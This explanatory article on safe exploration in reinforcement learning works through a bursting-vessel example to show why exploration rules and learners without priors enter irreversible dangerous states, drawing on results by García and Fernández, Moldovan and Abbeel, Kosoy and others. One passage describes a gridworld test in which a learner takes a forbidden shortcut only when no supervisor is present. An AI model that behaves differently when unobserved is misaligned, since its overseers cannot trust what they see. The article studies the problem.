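# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: why a learner without priors may enter dangerous states before it has seen a bad outcome

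## What reinforcement learning is, and what it means to start without priors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or learner, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number that scores the result. Over many steps, it comes to favour actions that lead to higher scores. The method has produced superhuman players of Go, StarCraft and Dota. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that most of its successes were in simulators, where a learner can try anything without meaningful consequences. In a chemical plant or a hospital ward, some errors break equipment or injure people, and some can't be undone.

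Safe exploration means trying new actions in order to learn while avoiding unacceptable harm in the process. It is hardest for a learner that begins with no knowledge of a system's limits, because it cannot tell whether a state is harmful until it has entered it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that still limits the use of such learners in the real world.

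### A vessel that bursts at 100 °C

A learner controls the temperature of a vessel that starts at 60 °C and can range from 0 to 100 °C in 10-degree increments. At each step it chooses "up", "hold" or "down", which raises the temperature by 10 degrees, leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 10 ("down" at 0 changes nothing). The reward is the new temperature divided by 10, as it might be for a chemical process that yields more at higher temperatures. At 100 °C the vessel bursts, the learner receives −1,000 instead of 10, and the task ends, with no second vessel to try. The learner isn't told any of these rules. It can only read the temperature, choose one of three actions and see the reward that follows.

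The temperature is the state, the situation in which the learner has to choose. The three buttons are the actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, for instance "go up below 90, hold at 90". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper that sets out small test worlds for learners, uses the standard formal model for such problems, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting state and a transition rule, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The vessel's dynamics involve no chance. For example, "up" at 60 always leads to 70.

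A learner aims at the reward over a whole run, and later rewards usually weigh less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts γ to the power t times its face value. The value of a state s under a policy π is the average discounted sum that the policy earns from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

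Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over any randomness in the dynamics and the policy. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call maximizing this average risk-neutral, because the objective doesn't depend on how much outcomes vary around the average.

With γ = 0.9, holding at 60 forever gives a reward of 6 per step, for a value of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Going up three times and then holding at 90 gives rewards of 7, 8, and then 9 at every later step, for a value of 7 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 90 = 87.1, the highest of any policy. Going up four times gives 7, 8, 9 and then −1,000, for a value of about −708. An engineer who knows the vessel can calculate these values on paper. The learner can only estimate them from rewards it has received, and it has received none before its first step.

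So the learner faces a trade-off between exploiting and exploring. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far. Exploring, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes it, means taking an action that does not look ideal at present but helps the learner find out about its environment. A vessel learner that has pressed "hold" once knows of a reward of 6. If it only exploits after that, it may stay at 60 permanently and forgo the 27 points between 60 and 87.1. But the button that earns those points also bursts the vessel on the fourth press. Caution has practical drawbacks too. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that constraints on exploration often make learners overly conservative, and that heavy penalties for early violations can keep them out of risky but rewarding regions.

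### Harm during learning and harm by the finished policy

A learner can do damage while it learns, and the policy it ends up with can do damage in use, but either can happen without the other. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The best way to deliver coffee may be perfectly safe, but the robot might hit people or throw the coffee while learning how. In the vessel example, the best policy stops at 90 and never causes harm. A learner might burst 500 simulated vessels before finding that policy. This does no damage, because a simulation can always be restarted; as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) puts it, unacceptable outcomes do not exist there. Bursting 500 real vessels would have led to the same policy, so inspecting the policy alone can't show whether the learner did damage while learning.

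Research on safe reinforcement learning does not always separate safety during learning from safety at deployment. García and Fernández define the field as learning in problems where it matters to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that guarantee nothing about safety during learning. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, find whole families of methods that can learn how an unknown system behaves but guarantee safety only at deployment. Other work states the two requirements separately. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) sets one safety constraint for the exploration phase, which must hold in every episode (a run from start to finish), and another for the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring how well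 the final policy does its task, whether it respects the constraints, and how much safety cost the learner accumulated over the entire training.

Definitions of what counts as unacceptable differ, even when they use the same terms. Vignola and colleagues require the expected cost of every episode, including the first, to stay below a threshold d. If a burst costs 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that bursts one vessel in a hundred meets this requirement. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an expected total cost treats a rare severe event like a series of frequent mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour during training.

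Roderick and colleagues set a stricter requirement that, with high probability, the learner takes no dangerous action at any step of an arbitrarily long run. They warn against confusing this with a guarantee that applies to each step separately. A vessel can burst only once, so the guarantee needs to cover the whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that 1,000 steps in a row are all safe is only about 0.37, and it keeps falling towards zero as the run continues.

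### Harm is an event, a penalty is a signal

The harm is the torn steel and escaping hot liquid when the vessel bursts. The −1,000 is a penalty, a low reward or cost signal that the learner receives when something bad has happened. The two are easy to confuse because designers choose penalties to represent harms, but a learner adjusts only to the signal.

A learner can cause harm without receiving a penalty. Leike and colleagues built a test world to show this, using a reward function that the learner observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers actually want. In this world, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and a supervisor is present in half of the episodes on average. The learner loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The performance function deducts the 30 points every time, but in unsupervised episodes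 the learner receives no signal that it has done something its designers did not want.

The penalty can also arrive late. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who loses balance. The reward at that instant may still be zero, and the negative reward comes with the fall, when no action can prevent it any more. The vessel is an easier case because the burst and the penalty occur in the same step, but the learner still receives the penalty only once the vessel has burst. The earlier rewards give no warning. They rise from 7 to 8 to 9, so the learner receives its highest reward one press before the burst.

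In a simulation, the learner receives the reward of −1,000 but no real vessel bursts, so simulators are attractive wherever they are accurate enough. Ray and colleagues doubt that simulators will be accurate enough for very complex systems or for tasks in which learners deal with people, and they expect these difficulties to push training into the real world.

### The five things a learner without priors lacks

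A prior is anything the learner has before its first action that bears on what is dangerous. It may be a belief or an assumption, a policy to start from, or a built-in reference value such as a setpoint, the value at which a thermostat tries to hold a room. García and Fernández observe that most reinforcement-learning algorithms begin with no external knowledge of their task. Taken strictly, for the vessel, that comes to five absences:

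- There is no model of the dynamics. The learner does not know that "up" adds 10 degrees, or that it heats the vessel at all.
- No state has a label. The thermometer has no red line, and 100 is a reading like any other.
- There is no policy known to be safe. "Always hold" would in fact keep the vessel whole for ever, but the learner has no grounds for believing so.
- There is no assumption that similar states behave alike. To this learner 80 and 90 are two names, and what happened at 80 is no evidence about 90.
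- There is nobody to ask. No operator stands by who has run such a vessel before.

Without priors, the learner starts out able only to tell one reading from another, choose among its three actions, and rank a higher reward above a lower one.

A learner given one of these pieces of knowledge still lacks the others. If it knows only the dynamics, it can predict that a fourth "up" leads to 100 but has no reason to avoid it. If it knows only that 100 is bad, it does not know which button leads there. Roderick and colleagues study a learner close to the second case. It knows all the rewards beforehand, so it knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but because it does not know the dynamics, it still has to find out which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every choice is dangerous.

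Roderick and colleagues also give that learner an initial set of states and actions that are certainly safe, and bounds on how far the dynamics of one state and action can differ from those of another. Such additional help is typical. The learner of Vignola and colleagues starts with an approximate model of the dynamics with a known limit on its error, and assumes that at least one policy is safe under every model within that limit. *Guardian* (2025) provides the most complete labels, through an external rule that marks every action in every state as permissible or forbidden. The 2022 work on reward-free learning leaves the environment unknown but assumes a safe baseline policy. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the learner can ask a user to judge situations it has never entered. In their test of safe exploration, Leike and colleagues put a robot on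 an island, where it breaks if it enters the water, and let it observe its distance to the nearest water cell. The vessel learner has a thermometer but no measure of how many degrees remain before the vessel bursts.

The survey *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes safe exploration as changing the exploration process using external knowledge. Sometimes very little knowledge is enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and needs only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to decide between buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers.

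But a prior has to be right about the danger, and some common priors are not. Many learners estimate rewards with a neural network, which tends to give similar estimates for similar states. This tendency acts as a prior even if nobody meant it as an assumption about safety. In the vessel, it makes the dangerous temperature look better than the safe ones. A learner that fits a straight line through the rewards 7, 8 and 9 will expect a reward of 10 at 100 °C.

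## Why a learner that knows nothing tries the dangerous action

A learner that has reached 90 °C without an accident has three buttons and no bad experience with any of them. Whether it presses "up" depends on its exploration rule, which decides when to try something other than the best-known action. The oldest rules choose at random. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts most of the more advanced rules into two families: those that favour actions whose value is uncertain, and those that add a reward for novelty. All these rules take the vessel learner to 100 °C, but at very different speeds.

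### Random choice

The simplest explorer ignores its rewards and presses each button with probability 1/3. The temperature then drifts up and down, and a short calculation gives the vessel's average lifetime. Number the temperatures from level 0 (0 °C) to level 10 (100 °C), and let dₖ be the average number of steps from level k to the first arrival at level k + 1. At level 0 only "up" changes anything, so d₀ = 3. At any higher level, one press in three succeeds, one changes nothing, and one costs a level that the learner must climb again:

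$$d_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_k + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_{k-1}+d_k\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_k = d_{k-1}+3 = 3(k+1)$$

Adding these up from level k to level N gives

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}3(j+1)=\frac{3\left[N(N+1)-k(k+1)\right]}{2}$$

With k = 6 and N = 10, this comes to 102 steps, so at one press a minute the vessel lasts an hour and 42 minutes on average.

Most learners mix chance with what they have found out. They keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the highest entry, and with a small probability ε it picks any action at random:

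$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon\\ \arg\max_a Q(s_t,a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the simple way to explore, and warns that too much exploration can cause unsafe behaviour.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner has already found that holding at 90 earns the most reward. One step in ten is random, and one random press in three is "up", so each step at 90 has a 1/30 chance of bursting the vessel. The learner therefore bursts it after an average of 30 steps there, even though it has found the best policy. *Don't do it* (2022) points out that a random action without a safety check could damage the learner or others, and proposes choosing at random among safe actions only. That requires rules for identifying safe actions, which the vessel learner doesn't have.

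Designers often lower ε as learning goes on. But the standard proof that Q-values converge to the true values requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. If ε shrinks slowly enough to meet that requirement, the learner will eventually press "up" at 90, but if it shrinks faster, the learner may stop exploring before it finds the best policy.

Boltzmann exploration, another rule that Hao and colleagues describe, ties the randomness to the estimates:

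$$p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ sets how close the choice comes to pure chance. The learner seldom presses a button with a low estimate, so a low estimate for "up" at 90 would protect the vessel. But before the first burst, "up" at 90 has only the starting value that the designer gave it.

### Optimistic starting values and R-MAX

Random exploration spends many steps on buttons whose effects the learner already knows. Optimism under uncertainty avoids this by valuing an untried action as highly as the evidence allows, so that it gets tried. In the simplest version, the designer starts every Q-value at the most the learner could possibly earn and lets it always choose the highest entry. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a highest possible reward of 10, that ceiling is 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200. After each step, an algorithm called Q-learning corrects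 the entry for the action just taken:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, the first "hold" at 90 lowers the entry for "hold" to 200 + 0.1 × (9 + 190 − 200) = 199.9. The entry for "up" is still 200, and the difference of 0.1 is enough to make the learner prefer "up".

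*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) turned optimism about untried actions into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm keeps a model of the environment with one fictitious state, where every action earns the highest possible reward forever. In this model, any action the learner has not yet tried often enough leads to the fictitious state. The learner computes the best plan for the model and follows it. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this plan either earns close to the best possible reward or gives the learner new information. They also show that, with high probability, the learner gets near the best average reward within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

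With the same discount factor, an R-MAX learner that has tried "hold" at 90 compares

$$\text{hold: } \frac{9}{1-0.95}=180 \qquad\qquad \text{up: } \frac{10}{1-0.95}=200$$

and goes up. Another discount factor would change both numbers in proportion and leave the order as it is. More experience at 90 doesn't help either, since after a thousand uneventful steps "hold" is still worth 180 and "up" 200. There are only 30 combinations of a temperature below 100 and a button. If one try of each is enough, the learner bursts the vessel within a few dozen steps, and it does so with certainty.

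R-MAX needs one fact in advance, the highest possible reward. This limits how good an untried action can be, but nothing in the algorithm limits how bad it can be.

When outcomes involve chance, one try isn't enough. The proof requires more than (4NTR/ε)³ tries of each action in each state. N is the number of states, T is the number of steps an optimal policy needs to get close to its long-run average, R is the highest reward, and ε here is the permitted error. If N, T and R are all 10 and the error is 1, that is 64 billion tries. This is a worst-case figure, but a learner with a single vessel could not try "up" at 90 even twice.

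Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a learner in a state where one action is right and the others lead to states of very low value. Without prior knowledge, they write, the learner cannot conclude that the right action is good until it has tried the others, so it can learn only if it can return to that state many times. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example of an environment without this property, a small grid world. An explorer adapted from R-MAX makes a risky second move that turns out to be safe, then a risky third move that gets it stuck. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a negative result that applies well beyond this algorithm.

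### Upper confidence bounds

R-MAX gives every insufficiently tried action the same credit. Upper confidence bounds, or UCB, adjust the credit to the amount of evidence. The rule comes from problems with a single state, where the learner chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left[Q_t(a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}\right]$$

Qₜ(a) is the average reward from action a so far, Nₜ(a) is the number of times the learner has taken it, and c is a constant that sets how much the learner explores. The square root measures how uncertain the average is. It shrinks each time the learner takes the action and grows slowly while the learner takes others.

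If the vessel learner applies the rule separately at each temperature, all three buttons have a count of zero when it first reaches 90. The rule ranks untried actions above all others, so the learner presses each button once before repeating any, and it presses "up" within its first three choices at 90. Because ln t grows without limit, a learner with a supply of vessels would eventually press "up" again even after a burst.

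The uncertainty range also has a lower end, Q minus the same square root, which the rule doesn't use. A designer could have the learner maximize this lower end instead, but it is minus infinity for an untried action, so the learner would never try a second button.

### Novelty and curiosity bonuses

The rules so far change how the learner chooses. A novelty bonus changes what it earns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the new reward as the environment's own reward e plus a bonus i. Where the learner can count its visits n to a state, earlier work used

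$$r_t=e_t+i_t,\qquad i_t=\frac{1}{n_t(s)}\ \text{ or }\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t(s)}}$$

With the square-root version of the bonus, the learner receives rewards of 8, 9 and 10 as it climbs from 60, instead of 7, 8 and 9, because each temperature is new. If it holds at 90, the reward is 9.71 on the second visit and 9.1 on the hundredth, so staying becomes less attractive the longer it stays.

Counting fails when the learner sees camera images, since almost no image occurs twice. Burda and colleagues therefore use two neural networks. One has fixed random settings and turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The other learns to predict those numbers from the observations the learner has met so far, and its error is the bonus:

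$$i_t=\lVert \hat f(x_t)-f(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The error is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. If a learner has only seen vessel readings up to 90, a reading of 100 would produce a large error, so the learner would receive a large bonus in the same step that bursts the vessel.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game full of deadly obstacles. In the episode they plotted, many of the spikes in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agent also kept seeking out dangerous objects, which they call "dancing with skulls", perhaps because it had rarely encountered them.

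They also compared a version that stops counting future bonuses at "game over" with one that keeps counting them into the next game. The continuing version explored more, and one run with the bonus as its only reward found 21 rooms. They argue that a player whose future is worth nothing after a game over may become too cautious, when the real consequence is having to replay the beginning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that a curiosity-driven agent learns to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring" to it. This works in a video game, but when a single vessel bursts there is no level to restart, so boredom with repetition can't teach the learner to avoid the burst.

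### Rewards that point towards the danger

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that epsilon-greedy and R-MAX make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, and that strategies which explore coherently over many steps could do more harm than random actions. The vessel example supports this, since a learner that follows its rewards upwards reaches 100 °C in exactly four steps. Random presses take 102 steps on average, and only one run in 81 gets there in the first four.

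A learner can try the dangerous action without an exploration rule. If it extends the line through its past rewards to 100 °C and assumes it could hold there, it values "up" at 200 and "hold" at 180, as R-MAX does. R-MAX assumes the reward of 10 by design, while the line-fitting learner infers it from its data.

Collecting more data first would make matters worse. A learner that visits all ten temperatures from 0 to 90 gets rewards that lie exactly on a line, with no sign of a break above 90.

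### What the learner knows after one burst

García and Fernández remark that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state as undesirable. A learner that stores each state separately learns very little from the visit. Suppose there is a second vessel after all. When the optimistic Q-learner bursts the first one, its entry for "up" at 90 falls from 200 to 200 + 0.1 × (−1,000 − 200) = 80, which is low enough that it won't press that button there again. The other 29 entries don't change. Even the entry for "up" at 80 doesn't fall, because Q-learning values 90 by the best button available there.

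If the learner also has a pressure gauge with ten possible readings, its table has ten entries for "up" at 90, one for each reading. A burst at one reading changes only that entry, so an optimistic learner that encounters all ten combinations bursts ten vessels.

Roderick and colleagues counted such accidents in two simulated worlds: a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and a platform game in which a bad jump dooms the player. They ran epsilon-greedy, R-MAX and MBIE. MBIE is an optimistic algorithm that explores only states that may lie on the way to the goal.

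| Algorithm | Unsafe states met, grid world | Unsafe states met, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |

The figures are averages. Goal-directed optimism caused far fewer accidents than exhaustive optimism, but still more than 80 in each world. Roderick and colleagues also helped all three learners by giving them a measure of which situations resemble each other, because exploring without it would have taken too long.

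### Learning to keep away from the edge

A learner can also become cautious about its own exploration, as in the cliff-walking problem, a standard textbook example. The learner crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step, but a step over the edge loses it 100 and sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge.

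Q-learning finds this path, since its update assumes that the learner will take the best action next. An algorithm called SARSA uses the action a′ that the learner really takes next, random ones included:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The published experiment used epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1. With four directions to move in, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5 per cent chance of a random fall, or about 22 per cent over ten such steps. SARSA's estimates include these falls, so it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, its score levels off at roughly −25 per episode, against roughly −50 for Q-learning, which learns the better path along the cliff but keeps falling because of its random moves.

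How cautious SARSA becomes depends on how much it explores. The textbook section *13.7 On-Policy Learning* gives the values of two actions in the same state of another small world:

| Algorithm | "Right" | "Up" | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | up |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | up |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | right |

When 20 per cent of moves are random, the route through "up" is too dangerous, so SARSA prefers "right". In the cliff example, SARSA would also move back to the edge if the designer gradually reduced ε to zero.

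For the vessel, SARSA with ε = 0.1 would learn to stay below 90, because at 90 a 1-in-30 chance of losing 1,000 points loses about 33 points a step on average, against a reward of 9. But it would learn this by bursting the vessel. Similarly, in the cliff task, SARSA has no more evidence than Q-learning that it should avoid the cliff before its first fall, because every step so far has had a reward of −1, wherever it was taken.

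### Would a learner that never explores be safe?

To avoid bursting the vessel through exploration, a designer might have the learner always take the best-known action. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and this greedy learner breaks ties at random. At 60, it presses some button, receives a positive reward, and from then on prefers that button at 60 to the two it has never tried. It likewise keeps repeating its first press at each new temperature.

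This learner bursts the vessel only if its first presses at 60, 70, 80 and 90 are all "up", which happens in one run out of 81. It is equally likely to find the best policy, which requires its first presses to be "up" at 60, 70 and 80 and "hold" at 90. In the other 79 runs, it doesn't burst the vessel but settles for a worse policy, such as holding at 60 forever.

Even this safety depends on the scale of the rewards, because the starting value of zero happens to be lower than every reward the learner receives on the way up. If we subtract 20 from every reward, "hold" at 90 gives −11, while the untried "up" still has a value of zero. The same greedy program is now an optimistic learner, and it presses "up" by its third choice at 90. To pick a starting value that keeps the learner cautious, the designer has to know in advance which rewards it will receive. A greedy learner that fits a line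 through its rewards isn't safe on either scale, because after 7, 8 and 9, or −13, −12 and −11, the line predicts the highest reward for "up".

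## What no learner can guarantee without prior knowledge

Every exploration rule so far either takes the vessel learner to 100 °C or may leave it with less reward than it could have earned. A cleverer rule would not escape this choice. To see why, suppose there are two kinds of vessel:

- In world A, the vessel bursts at 100 °C and the learner receives −1,000, as before.
- In world B, the vessel has thicker walls. It runs safely at 100 °C, and the learner can hold it there for 10 points a step for ever.

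Up to 90 °C, the two vessels give the same readings and the same rewards.

### Two vessels that look alike up to 90 °C

A learner's choice can depend only on what it has observed, and perhaps on a random number. It observes the same things in both worlds until it first presses "up" at 90 °C, so the probability q that it ever presses "up" there is the same in both. In world A, q is the probability that the vessel bursts. In world B, 1 − q is the probability that the learner never reaches 100 °C and so earns at most 9 points a step instead of 10. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a learner can't make both small, no matter how much it computes or how long it first collects data at lower temperatures.

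With a discount factor of 0.95, a learner that never raises the temperature from 90 °C loses 20 points in world B (180 instead of 200), while one that raises it at once loses 1,180 points in world A. An engineer who knew these figures might gladly give up the 20 points. But the learner doesn't know them, and in a third world 100 °C might give 1,000 points a step, so the learner can't put a limit on how many points it loses by being cautious.

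*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a starker pair of worlds. In one, action a gives 1 point a step, and action b leads to a state that gives no points forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The learner has no cautious option like "hold", so its first action may trap it in the state with no reward. Kosoy measures the loss as regret, which is an optimal policy's reward minus the learner's. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of these two worlds.

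*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

The argument rests on four premises, and each remedy denies one of them:

- The evidence is identical. If the weaker vessel creaked at 90 °C, the learner could treat the two differently, but it would also have to know that creaking is a bad sign.
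- The learner has no prior. It could make do with a belief about which world is more likely, a policy known to be safe, or an assumption that similar temperatures have similar effects.
- The harm is irreversible. A learner with a second vessel could press "up" once, see what happens and act correctly from then on.
- There is nobody to ask. An operator could tell the learner which vessel it has, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that a learner with a mentor can avoid catastrophe with high probability.

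Huang, Yang and Liang state in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* that a learner that starts with no information about the system cannot ensure, even with high probability, that it will never violate its safety constraint. Their learner therefore needs a safe baseline policy, even though it knows in advance the cost of each action in each state.

Kosoy sees the difficulty as getting prior knowledge into the algorithm. The need for that knowledge isn't a great obstacle in itself, because for any task a person can do, somebody already has it.

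### How much a belief changes

Suppose the learner at 90 °C believes with probability p that it is in world A. If it wants the highest average reward, it should go up only if

$$p\cdot(-1000)+(1-p)\cdot 200>180\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<\frac{20}{1200}=\frac{1}{60}$$

A learner that puts the chance of a burst at 1 in 50 stays at 90, and one that puts it at 1 in 100 goes up. Waiting doesn't change either belief, even after a thousand steps, because "hold" at 90 gives a reward of 9 in both worlds. Whether the learner goes up therefore depends on the belief it had before the first step.

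The threshold also depends on how much the learner values later rewards:

| Discount factor | Value of "hold" | Value of "up" in world B | "Up" pays if the chance of a burst is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 100 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 200 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.99 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

A learner with a higher discount factor accepts more risk, because it gives more weight to the extra point it earns at each later step while the penalty stays the same. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold approaches 1 in 10. A designer can lower the threshold by raising the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000.

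None of this protects the vessel if the belief is wrong. If a factory installs 1,000 vessels of the weaker kind and each vessel's learner estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a burst, all 1,000 vessels burst.

### Environments without traps

Theorists most often drop the assumption that harm is irreversible. A trap is a state, such as the burst vessel, from which the learner can never return to good performance. In an ergodic environment, every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, so there are no traps. World B is ergodic because the learner can repeatedly heat the vessel to 100 °C and cool it again, whereas World A is not because no button repairs a burst vessel.

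Standard guarantees rely on ergodicity, which means the learner can always return to earlier states, because the algorithms behind them learn by trying everything. Under this assumption, a bad choice loses only a limited amount of reward, and a long enough run makes up for it. Without it, trying everything leads the learner into states it can't recover from. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every such trap they encounter.

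Some proofs allow traps but assume that the learner returns to its starting state after each episode, so no trap has a lasting effect. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, as Plaut and colleagues note, a learner that has entered Hell counts as successful, because all actions there are equally bad.

Some proofs need less than full ergodicity. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes only recoverability, meaning a learner can follow the worst possible policy for a while and still obtain most of the value by switching to the best one. A plant that replaces every burst vessel could meet this condition. Without recoverability, no learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than time in general environments, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

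In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel criticize authors for presenting ergodicity as "a harmless technical assumption". They write that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them to any reasonable extent.

### Exploring only where the learner can probably return

Moldovan and Abbeel turn ergodicity from an assumption about the environment into a requirement on the learner. Their learner starts in a home state s₀ with a belief β, which assigns probabilities to the possible dynamics. An exploration policy πₒ is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the learner at a random time T, some return policy πᵣ brings it home with probability at least δ:

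$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\!\left[B_{s_0}\right]\right]\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here P is the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know and has only a belief about. S_T is the state at the moment of recall, and B is 1 if the learner gets home and 0 if it doesn't. A robot helicopter that follows a δ-safe policy can land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenter decides to stop.

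A list of forbidden actions isn't enough to define safety, because an action whose risk is acceptable once may lead to certain ruin if the learner keeps repeating it. Requiring that a way back exists isn't enough either. If the way back lies to the left in one possible world and to the right in another, the learner can be certain that it exists without knowing which way to go.

Planning with the average of the possible dynamics can also go wrong. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, and both are equally likely. Under the average dynamics, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so a planner that uses the average predicts that enough pushes will always open it.

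The correct definition is hard to apply. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for deciding this would also solve 3SAT, a problem about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and nobody knows an efficient method for 3SAT.

The learner therefore checks a stricter condition that a computer can evaluate quickly. This condition uses the average dynamics but subtracts a correction wherever the learner is uncertain. In the grid world, the correction for a move that either always works or never works is 2w(1 − w), where w is the probability the learner gives to the move working. The result is a lower bound on the probability of getting home. The learner first computes the return policy with the highest lower bound. It then looks for the exploration policy that it expects to yield the most information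 while keeping the bound at or above δ. After every step, it updates its belief and plans again.

The stricter condition makes the learner more cautious than necessary. In one test, the way back had an 80 per cent chance of being open, but the method treated the 20 per cent risk as 40 per cent, so it allowed the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

The test worlds were grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The learner could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the neighbouring squares. In one world, it delayed a move until it had seen enough of the map to know it could return. Across randomly generated grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the learner explored.

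Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
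| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A constraint based on the average dynamics did just as badly, even when set to 0.98. Safety helped learning here because a stuck rover stops learning.

But the rover began with a terrain model of the area and knew which slopes it could climb. A vessel learner that considers worlds A and B equally likely has no such knowledge, so it could go to 100 °C only if its designer accepted a δ of 0.5.

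### Optimal in every world, and destroyed in this one

In the two-worlds argument, a learner may choose never to take the gamble. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that some learners don't have this choice. They consider learners with a guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. For each such environment ν, the guarantee requires that, with probability 1,

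$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\ \longrightarrow\ 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The first term is the highest value still attainable after the learner's history h up to time t, and the second is the value of the learner's policy π from there. Even a learner in a trap meets this requirement, because no policy can do better from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible as long as some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a computable policy would have at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

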